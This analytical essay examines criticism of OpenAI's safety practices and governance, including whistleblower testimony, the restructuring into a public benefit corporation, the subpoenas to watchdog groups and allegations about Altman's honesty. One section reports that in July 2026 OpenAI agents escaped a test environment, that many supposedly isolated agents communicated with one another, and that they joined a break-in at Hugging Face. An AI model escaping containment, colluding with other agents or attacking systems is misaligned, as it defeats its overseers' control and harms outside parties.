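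Saunders also thought it plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", and he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10% or more. He expected that it would probably take longer, and said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. Three years from the hearing is September 2027. If no such danger has appeared by then, that will be only weak evidence against a 10% estimate. His argument for preparing early does not depend on the short timetable, since he told senators that if the danger did not arrive in three years it would come in five or ten.

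### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested an early version of it in India through its Bing search engine. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, a spokesman confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

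This makes the India test the best-supported example of a skipped check, because the company that skipped the check has admitted it. The size of the test is less certain. The spokesman called the trials small, while Toner told the Senate that Microsoft had launched the model to "tens of thousands of users". She cited public reporting, so her sworn testimony adds little evidence beyond it.

Kokotajlo and Saunders later described the release as a direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. That is fair, but Microsoft ran the tests, and nothing published shows that OpenAI's leaders told it to go ahead. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI itself put speed first. It is stronger evidence for Toner's point that internal safeguards are fragile when money is at stake, since the review board could not restrain OpenAI's largest backer during preparations for a major launch.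 *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared another model to bypass the review board.

### The evidence of 2026

Saunders had warned senators about AI systems "autonomously conducting cyberattacks". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reports that the Senate was investigating OpenAI by September.

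In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). Four nonprofits filed a related suit that month, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days after it happened. No court has yet tested these allegations. The nonprofits are also suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, and they cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The claims against other companies make OpenAI look less exceptional, but they fit Saunders' view that the whole industry faced the same incentive to move fast.

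OpenAI can point to its conduct since the break-in, including giving METR access to internal records that a more defensive company would have withheld. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Saunders had described a company that chose the release date first and fitted the safety work around it, but in this case OpenAI gave up the date because of a safety test. However, it was under heavy scrutiny at the time, two months after the break-in and during a Senate investigation, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

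This evidence cannot settle what OpenAI did in 2023 and early 2024, because its models, staff and procedures have changed since. The break-in shows that the danger Saunders described was real and that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate in July 2026, but not that managers gave Leike's team too few resources or rushed an earlier release. Similarly, holding back a model in 2026 does not prove that OpenAI would have done so two years earlier. The reported exchange between two employees and executives about rushed testing, months before the break-in, is stronger evidence because it matches the habit Saunders described. If the account is right, that habit continued after he left. Computing budgets, release schedules and access logs from 2023 and 2024 would be better evidence still, and the California suit may reveal some of them.

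### The remedies and SB 1047

Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact in government, because staff did not know which agency would understand a technical concern or be able to act on it. He also wanted legal protection for people who report serious but lawful risks. Under his proposals, AI companies would have to allow outside testing before and after release and share the results, and an independent body would oversee them.

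He told Blumenthal that stricter requirements should apply only once tests show that a system has reached a dangerous capability. Companies should know those requirements in advance, he said, or they would have to decide what to do at the last minute, with billions of dollars already spent on a product and safety questions still open. He answered the objection that regulation would hold back innovation by arguing that a disaster would do more damage, as Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

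Saunders had already backed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and protected employees who warned the state attorney general of an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive developers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government. On 22 August 2024, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition.

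They replied that Congress was unlikely to act in time, and that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so moving away would achieve nothing. Their best argument was that OpenAI had already accepted most of the requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. If so, the bill would mainly let the public see whether companies kept their word. They suggested that OpenAI opposed the bill in bad faith, but a company can reasonably make a promise and still object to legal liability for breaking it. OpenAI said they had mischaracterised its position.

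The letter on SB 1047 is less careful than Saunders' testimony. In the letter, he and Kokotajlo state as fact that OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, a claim that rests on Aschenbrenner's account. But they asked for less than they had in the Right to Warn letter. SB 1047 protected only disclosures to government officials and let companies redact sensitive information, which largely resolves the objection about trade secrets.

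Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 later gave some safety staff the legal protection Saunders had wanted, but it does not require outside testing before release. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside evaluation, but Congress has not made it a legal requirement.

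## The OpenAI Files and the case against the leadership

By mid-2025 so many insiders had criticised OpenAI in public that two outside watchdog groups gathered their accounts in *The OpenAI Files* (2025), published on 18 June. The groups were the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology firms. Tyler Johnston, who compiled the report, is the Midas Project's founder and only employee, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). He had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

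The OpenAI Files is a website of more than 50 pages, drawn from legal complaints, press reports, open letters, social media posts and insiders' statements. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of this material was already public. The site is useful mainly as an index, and the strength of each charge depends on its original source.

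### Four areas of concern

Johnston sorted the material into four areas: restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The evidence in each ranges from signed documents to guesswork.

The best evidence on restructuring is OpenAI's own words. In 2019 the company promised to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a structure that would require it to balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. Nobody disputes either text. The weakest point is Johnston's rhetorical claim in The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), that the change may deprive each person of "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled". A charity for all of humanity owes no individual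 a share, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce its purpose on the public's behalf.

The strongest evidence on Altman's integrity is his signature on the documents that let OpenAI cancel vested equity, although it does not prove that he read them. The material on his earlier career is much weaker. According to Filonov's summary, managers at Altman's first company twice asked its board to remove him, and the start-up investor Y Combinator later forced him out amid accusations of absenteeism and self-enrichment. Gizmodo reports that Y Combinator's leaders deny firing him and say they only asked him to choose between their firm and OpenAI. Even if Filonov's summary is accurate, it would show little about what Altman told OpenAI's board years later.

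The exit agreements are also the best evidence on transparency, because the documents exist and OpenAI apologised for them. The same documents therefore support the case in two of the four areas. The charge that OpenAI broke its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team is weaker, because it relies on Fortune's unnamed sources and a disputed reading of the pledge.

The clearest possible conflict of interest is the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name but belonged to Altman. Helen Toner, the former director, said in May 2024 that he had never told the board he owned it, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Fortune, he had given up control of the fund in April 2024. His ownership is not in doubt, but the claim that he kept it from the board came from Toner. A list of Altman's investments is weaker evidence because it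 is only a best guess.

The issue later reached Congress. On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing and documents on conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. The letter adds little proof because it relies partly on news reports (Comer, 2026).

### Few witnesses behind many sources

The Tech Oversight Project counts more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. That figure exaggerates how much independent evidence there is about Altman. The front page quotes Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, saying she was not comfortable about Altman "leading us to AGI", and Ilya Sutskever saying he should not have his "finger on the button". Both quotations come from the same article in The Atlantic.

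The two also stood behind the board's decision to fire him. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on a later account of the firing, that the board's information came largely from Murati. Sutskever testified for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that most of the screenshots in his long memo to the directors had come from her. Her complaints, his memo and the board's reasons therefore overlap heavily. They still deserve weight, since Murati worked closely with Altman and saw firsthand how he ran the company. But she and Sutskever both signed the staff letter calling for his return, and both now run competing AI companies. Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, two other prominent critics, work at Anthropic.

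Johnston and his partners wanted to change OpenAI's plans, and their demands included keeping the limits on profit and putting the mission first. A collection of "documented concerns" naturally leaves out evidence in the company's favour. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, went further than the evidence when she said Altman had "refused to invest in product safety". Even Saunders credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities.

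The two groups state that they took no money or editorial help from Musk, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or any other competitor, but they do not name their funders in that statement. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune.

### The subpoena to the Midas Project

On 19 August 2025, two months after publication, a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. It was a legal demand for all the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston later recalled that OpenAI had wanted to know about "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". Futurism, which quotes him, adds that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas around that time, by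 NBC News's count.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Musk. He was responding to complaints from Encode, another advocacy group, which he said had taken Musk's side early in the case. OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk, a billionaire rival who was suing it, was paying for a campaign against it. But Kwon's explanation fits Encode, which had filed a brief in the case, better than the Midas Project, which had published a report and an open letter. It also does not explain why OpenAI needed so much information. Johnston said that Musk did not fund him and that he would gladly have said so if OpenAI had simply asked. He suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork while state regulators were deciding on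 the restructuring, though the timing alone cannot prove that motive.

Ten days after the visit to Johnston's home, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from inquiring further into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and Meta's possible part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

One of the sharpest objections to the subpoenas came from Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and could make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He said speaking up might put his whole career at risk. Former employees could be less willing to talk to a watchdog if OpenAI demands to see those conversations, even with the non-disparagement clause gone.

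### Who can overrule the chief executive

Under the original structure, the charity's board could fire the chief executive and had no duty to investors. It used that power in November 2023, but the staff and Microsoft forced it to back down within days. The episode weakens a simple defence of nonprofit control, because the legal right to remove a chief executive is of little use if exercising it would make the company collapse. Critics of the restructuring replied that this was a reason to strengthen the board.

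The limit on profits was a second safeguard. OpenAI's first outside investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. A limit that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which might happen if it built AI that could do most human work. The limit was meant to send most of that wealth to the public, and it also reduced investors' reward for taking extreme risks.

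In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Todor Markov, asked the judge in Musk's case to accept a brief arguing that the charity's control of the company was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that its leaders had pointed to that control when recruiting and reassuring staff. They feared that without it, the company would cut corners on safety and concentrate the benefits of powerful AI among its shareholders.

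The former employees had first-hand knowledge of what managers had promised them, but that did not establish whether the promises legally bound OpenAI. The judge refused to accept their brief, saying it did not help her analyze the order before her.

The state attorneys general had more power over the outcome. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a coalition of critics told them that the charity would breach its duty to the public and exceed its legal powers if it gave up control of the company. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control, though it still intended to end the profit caps. Lovely's *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring* records that the attorneys general agreed to a revised plan, with conditions, on 28 October.

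| | Capped-profit company | Public benefit corporation, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the chief executive | The charity's board could fire him directly | The company's board can fire him; the charity appoints that board and can replace it |
| Investors' returns | Limited, to 100 times the investment for the first investors | Unlimited |
| The charity's financial share | Whatever remained above the caps | 26% of the company |
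| Directors' duties | The mission came first | The mission alone on safety and security; a balance of interests elsewhere |
| Rights to AGI | The charity kept them | Microsoft can sell products based on it through 2032 |

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns slightly less of the company than Microsoft, which has 27%, but it still chooses the company's directors. Fortune (2026) confuses ownership with control when it describes the Foundation as having "ceded 74% control". Markov had said the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control, and by that test the final structure was a partial victory for the critics.

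The new rules may also leave the charity richer in ordinary circumstances. At the $500 billion valuation discussed in 2025, a 26% stake would be worth $130 billion, while under the old rules the charity had to wait for investors to reach their caps. The public loses most in the extreme case the cap was designed for, when nearly all the additional profit would have gone to the charity.

The condition on safety is the most important concession regulators obtained. Not For Private Gain explains that the company's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, which include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. The coalition welcomed this. But decisions about launch dates or computing budgets can affect safety without anyone calling them safety decisions, and in those cases the directors may also consider profit.

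The people who hold these powers also have little independence from the company. When the new structure took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the critics' coalition, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the safety committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. He called the outcome "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been", but saw a real chance that it could work if the boards used their powers.

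Nearly a year later his coalition was more worried. Not For Private Gain (2026) found early signs in September that the Foundation was not supervising the company as closely as the agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so. The coalition acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public. The coalition is not neutral, but the Foundation could answer these concerns by publishing what its safety committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in and how the committee responded. The agreements already require the company to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission.

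In July, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) called on the SEC to step in as well, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

### Altman's honesty under oath

When the board accused Altman in 2023 of not being consistently candid, it gave no examples. In May 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to fire him, wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying". Days later Toner gave examples on a podcast, including that the directors had no warning before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As directors, Toner and McCauley knew firsthand what the board had been told about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, but they relied on others' accounts of how Altman treated his executives.

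OpenAI responded with a review by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company announced that the lawyers had traced the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, and had found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding leaves open whether his conduct was misleading, since misleading conduct does not always require dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers treated particular incidents.

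Musk's lawsuit put these disputes before a court in April and May 2026. The most specific evidence was Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her lawyers had cleared a model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. This is stronger evidence than a general complaint about his character because the lawyers could confirm or deny giving the clearance. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2025 that when Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such advice. Altman could still have misunderstood or misremembered, so the evidence that his statement was false is stronger than the evidence that he lied.

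The jury ruled only that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, so neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can cite the verdict as a finding on his honesty. Musk's planned appeal would first have to overcome the ruling on timing.

### The plan to have governments bid for AGI

In a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI's leaders had planned, several years earlier, to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI about the allegation for *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. The company told Business Insider more generally that it disagreed with how Aschenbrenner had described its work. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI long after the events he described and did not name his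 sources, so in 2024 his claim was hearsay.

The allegation that OpenAI had considered playing world powers against one another became much more credible in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that it had reviewed documents from the time and spoken to people who had been there. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, which summarises the article, the idea came up after Page Hedley, then a policy adviser, presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested that the company could instead make money by setting world powers against each other. Futurism dates this to 2017. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous.

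OpenAI called that account "ridiculous". It said people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between countries, and that nobody took such a plan seriously. The New Yorker reported that executives liked the plan and abandoned it only after employees talked about quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, and Hedley later helped lead the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so both have reasons to see the company unfavourably. But documents from the time are harder to dismiss than recollections, and OpenAI conceded in its reply that some discussion took place.

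The later reporting supports the core of what Aschenbrenner had heard, but gives less support to his description of a settled plan to sell AGI. Clark described a way to get governments to fund a research organisation that had no AGI to sell, and the proposal dates from before Altman became chief executive. The episode does show that staff could once stop a leadership proposal by threatening to leave, the same kind of pressure that brought Altman back in 2023.
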